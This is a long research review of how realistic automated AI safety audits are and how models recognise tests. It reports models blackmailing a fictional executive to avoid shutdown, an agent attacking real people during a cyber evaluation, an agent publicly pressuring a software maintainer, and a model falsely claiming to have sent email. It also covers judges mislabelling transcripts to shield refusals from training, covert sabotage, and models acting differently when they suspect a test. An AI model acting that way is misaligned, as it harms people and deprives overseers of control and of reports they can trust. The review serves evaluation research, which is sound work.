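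Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The environment may be unconvincing, with fake-looking command output or an implausible user. The task itself may also seem suspicious, since few people have yet given a model the chance to sabotage safety research. Better simulation can make the environment more convincing, but the task remains unusual.

To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues collected records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A language model summarised the task in each record, and an improved version of Petri simulated the same tasks from scratch, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the environment. Three Claude models then compared a real and a simulated session side by side, in random order, to identify the test. The best was right 62 percent of the time, equivalent to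 a win rate of 38 percent, and most did worse than chance. When the same simulator ran the sabotage scenarios, all three models judged them more test-like than the real sessions, often citing the high stakes.

Those near-chance results have not held up well with newer models. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, started audits from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best single technique they tried still left the win rate below 20 percent. The tasks began identically, so the environment must still have made many of these audits recognizable.

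Souly and colleagues point out that a test whose tasks make the model suspicious can still represent its behaviour in real use if real users set the same tasks, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This reasoning does not apply to suspicion caused by a clumsily built test environment, because real users' computers do not produce fake-looking output.

### Real conversations that look like tests

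Kissane and colleagues also compared real records with one another, using ten coding sessions, ten chats in which a user asked for something harmful, and ten in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. Sonnet 4.5 rated the coding sessions the most realistic and the harmful requests the least. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same bias less strongly.

A realistic scenario can therefore have a low win rate because it is severe. Suppose a judge picks a real harmful chat as more realistic than a real coding session in only 20 percent of pairs. A flawless simulation of the harmful chat would also score 20 percent against coding sessions, but 50 percent against other harmful chats. A clumsy simulation of a routine bug fix might score 30 percent against the same coding sessions. Someone who chose tests by their win rate against ordinary sessions would keep the bug fix and discard the harmful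 chat, even though the chat is the better simulation.

The model under test can also mistake something real for part of a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave real users' harmful requests to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the models said in about 1 percent of their answers that they might be in a test. In a more serious case in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tampered with software during a UK AI Security Institute cyber evaluation in an attempt to attack real people outside it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were part of the simulation. Its suspicion did have some basis, because it was in an evaluation.

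Severity cannot explain all of the shutdown scenario's low score. Kissane and colleagues also compared it with the mixed set of 30 records, a third of them harmful chats, and it still scored close to zero at first. The judge evidently rated it less believable than real requests for harm. Part of the reason may be that the audit was a long coding session and the harmful records were chats, so the comparison did not separate the effect of stakes from that of format.

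### How far to trust a win rate

Menon tested how much the win rate depends on how the transcripts are presented. Petri produced ten audits, five about shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring software. Two judges compared each audit with ten real technical conversations, three times in each order. Both judges found a transcript more believable when it came second. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one audit "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but praised its "standard engineering practices" when it came second.

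Menon also had the judges rate every transcript separately. No audit's average rating exceeded that of any real conversation, so the ratings predicted a win rate of zero for the audits. Pairwise comparisons gave much higher win rates, even with both presentation orders counted equally.

| | Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Opus 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in win rate from coming second | 30 to 43 points | 7 to 9 points |
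| Win rate with both orders counted equally | 28% to 45% | 4.4% to 7% |
| Win rate predicted from separate ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Win rate without choices based on order (estimate) | 11% to 43% | 0% to 4% |

The bottom row comes from a simple model of the bias. Suppose that in a share b of pairs the judge picks the second transcript whatever it contains, and otherwise chooses on merit. Showing every pair both ways does not remove those choices. It turns them into coin flips, which pull the result towards 50 percent:

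observed win rate = b/2 + (1 − b) × win rate on merit

Here b equals the gain from coming second. With a gain of 43 points, an audit that the judge would always recognise on merit would still win 21.5 percent of its pairs. The ranges in the table allow for any combination of Menon's figures. Order could account for most of the apparent realism for Opus 4.5, but it cannot account for all of it for Sonnet 4.5.

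Averaging a judge's separate ratings can hide noise and make the judge look more certain than it is. If a judge rates an audit's realism 2, 3 and 7 on three attempts and a real record's 5, 6 and 7, the averages are 4 and 6, so the real record appears to win. But when each rating of the audit is compared with each rating of the record, the audit wins two of the nine comparisons and ties one, a win rate of about 28 percent if the tie counts as half a win. Separate ratings do have the advantage that the judge, like the target, sees one conversation and has nothing to compare it with.

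Menon's study was small, with two judges from one company and ten real conversations. It still bears on the rise from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, because Sonnet 4.5 also judged those audits. The rise is more credible than the level, since the judge and the question stayed the same, and both spoken suspicion and separate ratings also improved when the auditor had real materials. But 32.8 percent may exaggerate how convincing the audits had become. In Menon's pilot run, Opus 4.5 judged shutdown and monitoring audits that used real materials, and it identified the audit in all 50 comparisons, even though the audit was always in the favoured second position.

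### What a usable measure needs

A tester should show the judge every pair in both orders and report both the average result and the gap between the two orders. If the gap is large, the average reflects the judge more than the audit, and a judge with a smaller gap would be a better choice.

The real records need to match the audit in stakes, and preferably in format and length. Where severe records are scarce, the few that exist can serve as a baseline. If judges pick real harmful chats as more realistic than ordinary sessions in 20 percent of pairs, an audit of similar severity that is picked in 18 percent is already close to the best achievable rate. The records should also come from the target's own family of models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most genuine to all six judges, including those from other companies. Which model wrote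 a real record accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and having another model rewrite the last nine messages did not remove the effect. Souly and colleagues' real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, so their comparisons for the other two models may contain some of this bias.

Several judges are necessary because the same kind of audit can look convincing to one model and obviously false to another. Ahlqvist and colleagues had each target judge its own standard Petri audits, all run by Claude Opus 4.7. The win rate, or how often the judge picked the test as the real conversation, was 66 percent with Haiku 4.5, 12 percent with Sonnet 4.6 and 3 percent with Opus 4.7. Haiku 4.5 therefore had a consistent bias towards picking the test. The targets differed as well as the judges, but the win rate barely changed when Kissane and colleagues varied only the target.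 The target's own verdict matters most for interpreting its behaviour, but a stronger judge is also useful for finding flaws that the next model is likely to notice.

Some scenarios may have no comparable records, just as there were no records of a modern pandemic recession in 2019. A tester who wants to threaten a coding assistant with shutdown can still measure the simulator's realism by having it recreate ordinary sessions. The tester has to judge separately whether anyone would plausibly send such a threat, using what is known about how companies replace their models.

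## Making automated safety audits more realistic, and what that costs in severity

With Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic tried to make audits more realistic in two ways. It added a realism classifier, a language model that checks the auditor's messages before the target sees them and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic's researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand. Vague seeds had left the auditor to invent details, often badly, so the researchers added background, varied the names and places, and cut phrases suggesting that nobody was supervising the target. They also made temptations less conspicuous and moved them later in the conversation.

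Anthropic tried both changes on ten models and counted how often each model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. For Claude models, the median reduction in that rate was 37.2 percent with the classifier, 21.7 percent with the new seeds and 47.3 percent with both. A 47.3 percent reduction would take a model from voicing suspicion in 20 percent of audits to about 10.5 percent. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to have fallen too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

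The classifier is meant to remove flaws in the simulation, such as inconsistent command output, but leave oddities that the seed needs, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals. The boundary is not always clear, and the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

### Temptations that the target misses

Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the temptations now came late and among mundane material, and that some targets missed or ignored them, which likely explains the decrease.

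Suppose a faulty model tampers with a company's accounts whenever it detects a suspicious payment. If it detects the payment in nine audits out of ten, a single audit catches 90 percent of faulty models. If the auditor buries the payment in a long ledger and the model detects it only three times in ten, the audit catches 30 percent. If 20 of every 100 models are faulty, the chance that a passing model is faulty rises from 2.4 to 14.9 percent.

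A tester can limit this damage by recording whether the target read the incriminating line and reporting its conduct separately for the audits in which it did. The overall rate still matters because real temptations are often buried too, so it may better predict how often the target will misbehave at work. The rate among audits where the target read the line is better evidence of what it is disposed to do.

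### Realistic messages in an unrealistic story

Another approach replaced the auditor's prose with messages modelled on those of real users. Researchers took opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had a language model briefly describe each one. They used the paired descriptions and messages to get other models to turn a description into a message that a person might have typed. They then gave one of these models to a Petri auditor as a tool and ran ten audits on each of five scenarios that tested for flattery.

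The realism win rate of opening messages, measured against real ones, rose from 23 to 47 percent, but the win rate of whole audits did not improve.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. With the tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 percent of cases, down from 21 percent without it, but it still often objected to the harmful subject and to a story that developed too neatly. For example, people in a mental health crisis rarely test a chatbot's reasoning step by step. The tool could improve a message's wording, but the auditor still decided what to say and when.

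The judge also rated real conversations about harm as suspicious, but it seldom faulted them for having a neat story. The neat stories in the audits are therefore a flaw that a better auditor could correct.

### Letting the target criticise the auditor

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a method called critique refinement, which uses copies of the target to improve everything the auditor sends. At each turn:

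1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or the output of a command.
2. A copy of the target criticises whatever makes the draft look like part of a test.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. A copy of the target compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.
5. After a set number of rounds, the surviving version goes into the audit.

In the main version of the method, four drafts go through two rounds each. The four survivors then compete in a knockout tournament, and the target under test sees only the winner. For every action that enters the audit, the auditor therefore writes 12 versions and copies of the target make 11 comparisons.

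Extra rounds of revision help far more than extra drafts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 rounds on a single draft raised the win rate from 9 to 34 percent, while choosing among up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. Each round can remove a particular flaw that a new draft from the same auditor is likely to repeat.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the main version on 149 seeds. A judge also scored how concerning the target's behaviour was.

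| Target | Win rate, standard audits | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose slightly |

The win rate at least roughly tripled for the first three models, but it stayed well below 50 percent for all four. The targets also voiced suspicion less often. One of the researchers checked this by rating transcripts that judge models had flagged, usually without knowing which method had produced them. Of 52 matched comparisons, 31 showed less suspicion with critique refinement, 4 showed more and 17 showed no difference.

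### What the realistic audits brought out

Critique refinement made the audits of every target less blunt, slower to build up and longer. The share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9 to 38 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18 to 72 percent for GPT-5.5. The targets responded differently to these changes.

In one scenario, the target is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the standard audit, the target's instructions stated this and the conversation opened with a request for MDMA, which every target refused. In the more realistic version, the instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop, and the customer wanted sellers with solid reviews after a bad experience with a scammer. Sonnet 4.6 returned a ranked list of sellers and objected only a turn later, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused. The standard audit missed this weakness in Sonnet 4.6 because its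 request was too easy to refuse. Across the whole set, the number of audits in which Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a harmful request or a false belief rose from 4 to 19.

Opus 4.8 more often misreported its own work. In one long office task, it said it had sent a compliance notice to two people, but it had only written a file and had no way to send email. Standard audits of the same seeds were too short and offered too few tools for this to happen.

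GPT-5.5's improvement is harder to interpret because the realistic audit was also less severe. In a standard audit, the model monitored emissions at a power station, with instructions to act boldly. It found that the station had been giving the regulator false readings. Another false report was due in an hour when a director ordered the model to stand down, but it overrode the order and alerted the regulator. In the realistic version, no emissions limit had been exceeded, the manager was reachable and nobody told the model to stand down. It raised one alert through the proper channel and left the rest to management.

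The realistic audit may have shown that GPT-5.5 behaves well in ordinary conditions, but it removed the emergency that had provoked the drastic action. When the method produced a realistic audit of Sonnet 4.6 from the same seed, the scenario included the emergency, every manager was out of reach, and Sonnet 4.6 notified outsiders. Nobody tested GPT-5.5 in that situation. Because the target's criticisms shape each audit, two models no longer take the same test, and their scores are hard to compare for the same reason that it is hard to compare 110 banks that each devised their own crisis.

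Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a similarly ambiguous result from David Lindner, Victoria Krakovna and Sebastian Farquhar, whose audits of Gemini agents found that sabotage fell almost to zero when the environments became more realistic and the auditor gave fewer nudges to misbehave. Fewer nudges make a test milder as well as more realistic, so the result does not show how much of the fall was due to realism.

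### Spending the same computing budget on more attempts

Critique refinement's drafts and comparisons are expensive, and a tester could spend the money on longer audits instead. To compare the two, Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the limit from 30 turns to 235 and let the auditor go back and try different approaches. The median audit had eight branches for Sonnet 4.6, nine for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. The budgets matched only roughly. The longer audits cost 59 to 81 percent of what critique refinement actually cost, but 10 to 30 percent more than critique refinement would have cost if it had reused repeated text efficiently.

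For all three targets, the worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the audit with critique refinement, but it was much less realistic. Even the most realistic branch was less realistic than that audit.

| Target | Win rate, one standard audit | Win rate, most realistic branch | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
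| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

The middle column corrects for luck. The branch that scores best in a set of comparisons probably does so partly by chance, so the researchers used half of the comparisons to choose the branch and the other half to measure its win rate. Without this split, Sonnet 4.6's figure would have been 25.8 percent, and the extra branches would have seemed almost as good as critique refinement.

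The trade-off between realism and severity is smaller than it first appears, at least for Sonnet 4.6. As an audit went on, the auditor drifted from its seed. A judge rated how well the auditor followed the seed, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.85 to 0.88 for the first branch but only about half that from the fourth branch onwards. Some of the worst behaviour therefore came from tests of something other than the seed. When Ahlqvist and colleagues counted only branches that stayed close to the seed, the worst branch for Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36 for concerning behaviour, compared with 0.35 with critique refinement and 0.23 in a standard audit. For GPT-5.5, the worst such branch scored 0.37, up from 0.25 in a standard audit, whereas critique refinement had lowered the score.

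Taking the worst of several branches also gives a tester more chances to find serious misconduct, regardless of how severe each branch is. If each branch has a 10 percent chance of producing serious misconduct, a tester who runs eight independent branches has about a 57 percent chance of seeing some. This helps testers find out what a model might do, but it would be a mistake to treat the worst branch as typical. It would be fairer to compare the worst of several branches with the worst of several realistic audits, though that would cost several times as much.

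Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend more turns for testers who want to find as much bad behaviour as possible in current models, and critique refinement for those who worry that models behave well only because they suspect a test. A tester could sensibly do both, first using branches that take little compute to find a weakness, then using critique refinement to rebuild the few scenarios that exposed it and see whether the target still fails.

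### Real software around a simulated computer

Even with better messages, the target's instructions and tools can still look invented. DISH, the other method that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested, addresses this by running the target inside the coding software that people use with it, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The software supplies its own system prompt and tools, so the auditor doesn't have to invent them.

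The files and results are still fictional. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, when the target tries to open a file or run a command, DISH intercepts the request and the auditor writes the result. The software also inserts notes about the computer it runs on, such as the current folder. These notes could contradict the auditor's story, so DISH has the auditor rewrite them before the target reads them.

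On 24 coding seeds, half of them rewordings of the other half, DISH raised the win rate from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 percent for GPT-5.5. For three other models, the win rate rose only one or two points, which could be chance. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave the best result for every target, including 9 percent for GPT-5.5. DISH alone did not reduce the suspicion targets voiced, perhaps because the auditor still invented every command result.

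Anthropic made DISH an add-on to Petri 3.0, which separates the auditor and the target into components that a tester can change independently. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, its tool for testing one chosen behaviour in depth. It handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see the results as neutral. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, lists the realism classifier as off by default. When turned on, the classifier requires a realism score of at least 0.6 out of 1 unless the tester sets another threshold.

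Petri 3.0 also makes it easier to specify a scenario in advance. Researchers had language models write detailed plans for 16 scenarios in which a coding agent could sabotage safety research, covering the files, the tools and the user's personality. They audited Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview five times per scenario with the plans and five times without. Without a plan, the auditor invented a new workplace each time, so five repeats were closer to five different tests. Many suspected cases of sabotage in those audits followed nudges from the auditor. The researchers found no clear sabotage in any of the 160 audits. The plans made the tests easier to repeat and interpret, but a scenario that never produces sabotage could be either a fair test of a sound model or too mild.

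### Starting from real conversations

The surest way to make a conversation realistic is to use a real one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then count how often the replies contain various kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use these rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, they check the forecasts against actual use.

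Few of the simulated conversations look like tests. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Williams and colleagues compared them with forecasts based on prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, forecasts from the random sample got the direction of change right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those from the difficult prompts. A severe test can evidently be a poor guide to how often something will happen. For GPT-5.4, however, the random-sample forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.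 In the worst error, the forecast rate of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Sampling realistic conversations produces almost no severe tests, since most people ask for ordinary things. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million (the chance is about 10 percent). They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and then correcting for it.

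Suppose this failure happens only when the model keeps a company's books, which accounts for one conversation in 1,000. The failure rate among bookkeeping conversations is then one in 10,000. If the tester makes half of the million conversations about bookkeeping, about 50 failures should appear. Bookkeeping conversations are 500 times as common in this sample as in real use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure and recovers the true rate of one in 10 million. This makes the test far more severe while still accounting for how plausible the conversations are. But the tester has to guess which kinds of conversation are risky, and needs records of about 500 million conversations to find 500,000 about bookkeeping.

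Agents pose another problem because their next step often depends on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the missing tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge were guessing. This figure is not directly comparable with those for DISH, because both sessions shared a real beginning and the researchers had tuned the imitation against the same kind of judge. But it does show that better information can largely solve the problem of an auditor's invented command results.

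Outsiders do not have OpenAI's records. When Williams and colleagues started from the public WildChat dataset instead, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4 rather than 1.75. WildChat's age may explain some of that gap, since its conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a method by Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa that replays a real agent's session and adds a severe test prompt at the end. This removes most of the clues in the setting that would reveal a test. The tester still has to show that someone could plausibly make that request at that point, because a long, authentic coding session does not make a sudden invitation to commit fraud any more likely.

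### Can a target judge its own test?

Critique refinement uses the target model to identify what looks fake, because the aim is to remove the clues that this particular model would detect, and another model might miss them. The risk is that the method only fits the target's quirks as a judge. To check, Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. The win rates changed, but critique refinement and DISH still improved on standard audits, and the combination of the two still ranked first.

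A target model can inadvertently weaken its own test when it also critiques the auditor's drafts. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the critic and the model that chose between drafts, the judge's rating of how well the auditor followed its seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. On the ten seeds most prone to this problem, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 helped only in the critic role. About 9 percent of GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test, compared with 49 percent of Opus 4.8's, so GPT-5.5's advice often made an audit more realistic by steering it away from the temptation it was meant to present. However, Opus 4.8 more often refused to comment on high-stakes drafts, which kept the audit on its subject but left it less realistic.

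A model that wanted to pass could do this deliberately, by recommending harmless changes or by repeatedly choosing drafts with a flaw it would recognise later. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no such reasoning and expect they could detect this kind of collusion in current models, but they did not test for it. Their expectation is more convincing for the criticisms, which a tester can read, than for the choices between drafts, which the target makes without giving reasons.

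It would be safest to let the target point out flaws in the test but not decide what to do about them. A different model could choose between drafts, and a person or a third model could check that the temptation in the seed is still there. The tester could also run some audits with another model as the critic. If the audits the target helped shape are consistently milder, its advice is making the test easier, intentionally or not.

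## Whether an implausible test can still be good evidence

Making an audit realistic costs money and can make it less severe, so testers may be tempted to leave a scenario implausible. Anthropic's best-known safety experiments, from 2025, placed language models in a fictional office, where many of them blackmailed a fictional executive. Some people took the result as a warning, while others thought it showed little more than that a contrived plot can lead models to blackmail.

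### The case for implausible tests

The argument for using such scenarios has four premises:

1. Attackers look for a system's worst case, so typical use is a poor guide to what they will do.
2. A system with enough users will often meet situations that are rare in any one conversation.
3. People judge plausibility by what has already happened, so they dismiss some scenarios that later occur.
4. A single failure proves that a behaviour is possible.

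An attacker can make an unlikely situation happen on purpose. An office inbox is unlikely to contain both a plan to shut down an AI model and proof of an executive's affair by chance, but anyone who can email the office could forge both messages. But this reasoning justifies only tests of scenarios that an attacker could bring about. An outsider usually can't rewrite the model's standing instructions, make every manager unreachable or give the model new tools. Someone with that much control could probably do the damage without the model's help.

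The arithmetic of scale is simple. A model that fails in one conversation in ten million, and holds a billion conversations a day, fails 100 times a day. The difficulty is in knowing the rate:

failures per day = conversations per day × share in which the situation arises × share of those in which the model fails

Running the scenario measures only the last of these. Suppose the situation requires five independent coincidences. Few testers could say whether each occurs in closer to one conversation in 100 or one in 1,000. At a billion conversations a day, the situation would arise about once every ten days at the first rate and about once in 2,700 years at the second.

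Rare failures also tend to cluster, so an overall average can hide where the danger is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real outside systems, or about one in 120 million. But all four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic had found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have gone online, a rate of one in 47,000.

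Past experience is a poor guide to new systems. Less than a year after the blackmail experiments, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. As Lynch and colleagues recount, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. It had no secret to exploit and was not facing a shutdown, but it did pressure a person who stood in its way. Still, a scenario that came true is easier to remember than those that didn't. The unreliability of past experience also supports every strange scenario equally, so it can't help a tester choose between them.

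The fourth premise is the most secure. If a developer claims that its training rules out blackmail, one clear case refutes the claim, however contrived the circumstances. But the mere possibility of a failure shows little on its own, because a language model assigns some probability to almost any text. A failure matters more if it recurs or if the model persists with it through many steps. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that, after the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, the UK AI Security Institute called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". "Sustained" is more informative than "possible", because a chance string of bad text could not have kept an attack going for so long.

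### The case against them

Critics object first that a test's contrived setup may have caused the failure. If a tester removes every acceptable way to finish a task, the tester may learn only that models try to finish tasks.

Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, measured how much the lack of an alternative matters. The benchmark gives a model an ordinary instruction in a scene with a hidden hazard. In one task, a robot has to make up a buffer solution, but the two bottles hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine when mixed. In the basic version of each task, the only safe response is to decline and tell someone. Alt then added a safe way to do the job, such as a container of the right chemical. When models controlled the robot step by step, the share of episodes with an unsafe action fell from 40 to 25 percent. The missing alternative therefore explains some of the failures, but more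 than half remained.

A model can also recognise a test more easily when the scenario is implausible, and it might then behave well for the examiner or play along with the story. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that such recognition undermines evaluations as evidence and becomes harder to detect as models grow more capable.

The third objection is that elaborate plots divert effort from more common risks. In Alt's robot simulator, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out the hazardous action in 80 percent of episodes, even though the scene contained no villain, secret or threat. When the same model only had to say in chat what an imagined robot should do, it chose the hazardous action 2 percent of the time. Evaluators who spent their whole budget on text-based blackmail stories would have missed the hazardous behavior in the simulator.

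However, a failure that is a thousand times rarer than another deserves equal attention if it does a thousand times as much harm. A strange test can also expose the same fault as an ordinary one. Alt suggests that some of the unsafe robot actions came from a drive to complete the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a similar cause behind Mythos 5's attack on real people, though neither has direct evidence.

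### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models the job of handling email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. In the best-known version, the instructions gave the model the main goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

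Critics objected that the set-up left no ordinary way out. The researchers had already acknowledged that they deliberately limited the options, and that they placed the important facts so close together that a model might have taken the affair as a cue.

The criticism is correct that the model had no ordinary way to make sure it kept running, but the model could still have argued openly against the shutdown or let it happen. The results are therefore good evidence against any claim that these models would accept replacement rather than harm someone, but poor evidence of how often a model would choose blackmail if it had a week to appeal to a sympathetic manager.

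*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism of research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers had reported remarkable exchanges with a few animals, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of its signing followed prompts from its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming similarly relies too much on anecdotes, lacks a strong theory, often omits proper controls, and too readily describes models as having wants and beliefs.

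Not all of this applies to the blackmail experiments, because the researchers ran each model many times and varied the conditions. Some models still resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict over goals, and misconduct nearly disappeared when neither was present. But running one story a hundred times still only gives evidence about that story.

A threatening email does the same damage whatever produced it, which is a good reply to the complaint about wants and beliefs if the question is whether to trust that model in that office. But predicting what another model will do in a different office depends on knowing why the first one made the threat. A less dramatic office might be safe if the model was completing a familiar kind of story, but just as dangerous if it was protecting its goal.

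The 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues meets some of these criticisms, most clearly in an experiment on labelling. A model acting as judge reads a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would support mass surveillance. The judge has to label the transcript as compliant or non-compliant, and the correct label is always "non-compliant". Lynch and colleagues kept the transcripts fixed and changed only the information the judge received about how developers would use the label.

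| Judge | Wrong labels when "non-compliant" would train the refusal away | Wrong labels when "compliant" would count against the behaviour instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The right-hand column is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Since only the stated consequence changed, it must have caused most of the wrong labels.

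Lynch and colleagues also gave the judges a third label for declining to answer. Claude judges mostly used it, but between 4.4 and 26.7 percent of their labels were still wrong when a truthful label would have trained the refusal away. That rate is much lower, but the failure is much more worrying because the judge could have declined without penalty. The transcripts all involved refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the lower error rates of other companies' models do not show that those models are more honest in general.

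### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Four results compare the same model's conduct with and without signs that it recognised a test.

| Model and behaviour | With signs of recognition | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 6.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, blackmail | 0% | about 7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hazardous robot actions | 24% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, covert sabotage of research | 58% | 50% |

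The figures for Opus 4 come from a variant of the 2025 experiment in which the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle far more often when it concluded that the situation was real. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since a model that has already decided to behave well has no reason to avoid saying that the story looks staged.

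The robot result has another possible explanation. All three open-weight models in Alt's study were unsafe less often when their reasoning suggested they suspected a test. But suspicion appeared in 19 percent of single-answer episodes and 6 percent of those in which a model controlled a robot step by step. Models were also safer in the single-answer episodes, so the setting could account for part of the difference. In one episode, suspicion made the model's behaviour less safe. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, decided the evaluation probably called for mixing the chemicals, and poured the bleach into the acid.

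The Gemini result goes in the opposite direction, but it comes from only 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not.

Interventions are better evidence of cause than a model's remarks, because the researcher controls when the model recognises the test. The Sonnet 4.5 figures come from an experiment, described by Lynch and colleagues, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognition. The rise from 0 to about 7 percent shows that its perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. The new rate is still far below Opus 4's 96 percent, so later training may have helped considerably, unless the suppression removed only some of the awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports similar results from other experiments, where removing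 awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding awareness made it less common.

A cruder intervention is to tell the model what kind of situation it is in. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, of which 24 could distinguish test transcripts from real ones better than chance. They gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests, some with an added sentence about the context. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests. The rate fell to 13.2 percent when the researchers added that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 percent when they added that the situation was real.

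If these models behaved well only when they thought they were being tested, telling them that the situation was real should have made them comply more. Instead, both sentences seem to have reminded them that the answer mattered. Calling the situation hypothetical made no difference on average, but it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and added wording had a statistically significant effect, so most of these models barely reacted. They are also much smaller than companies' current best models, which may react differently.

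More realistic surroundings do not always bring out worse behaviour either. They did not in David Lindner and colleagues' audits of Gemini agents, though that may be because the auditor nudged the agents less.

Suspecting a test more often improves a model's behaviour than worsens it, so passes are less reliable than failures. The size of this difference depends on the model, and developers have published little about it for the newest ones. cheema objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of whether awareness of being tested improves or worsens the model's behaviour, or by how much.

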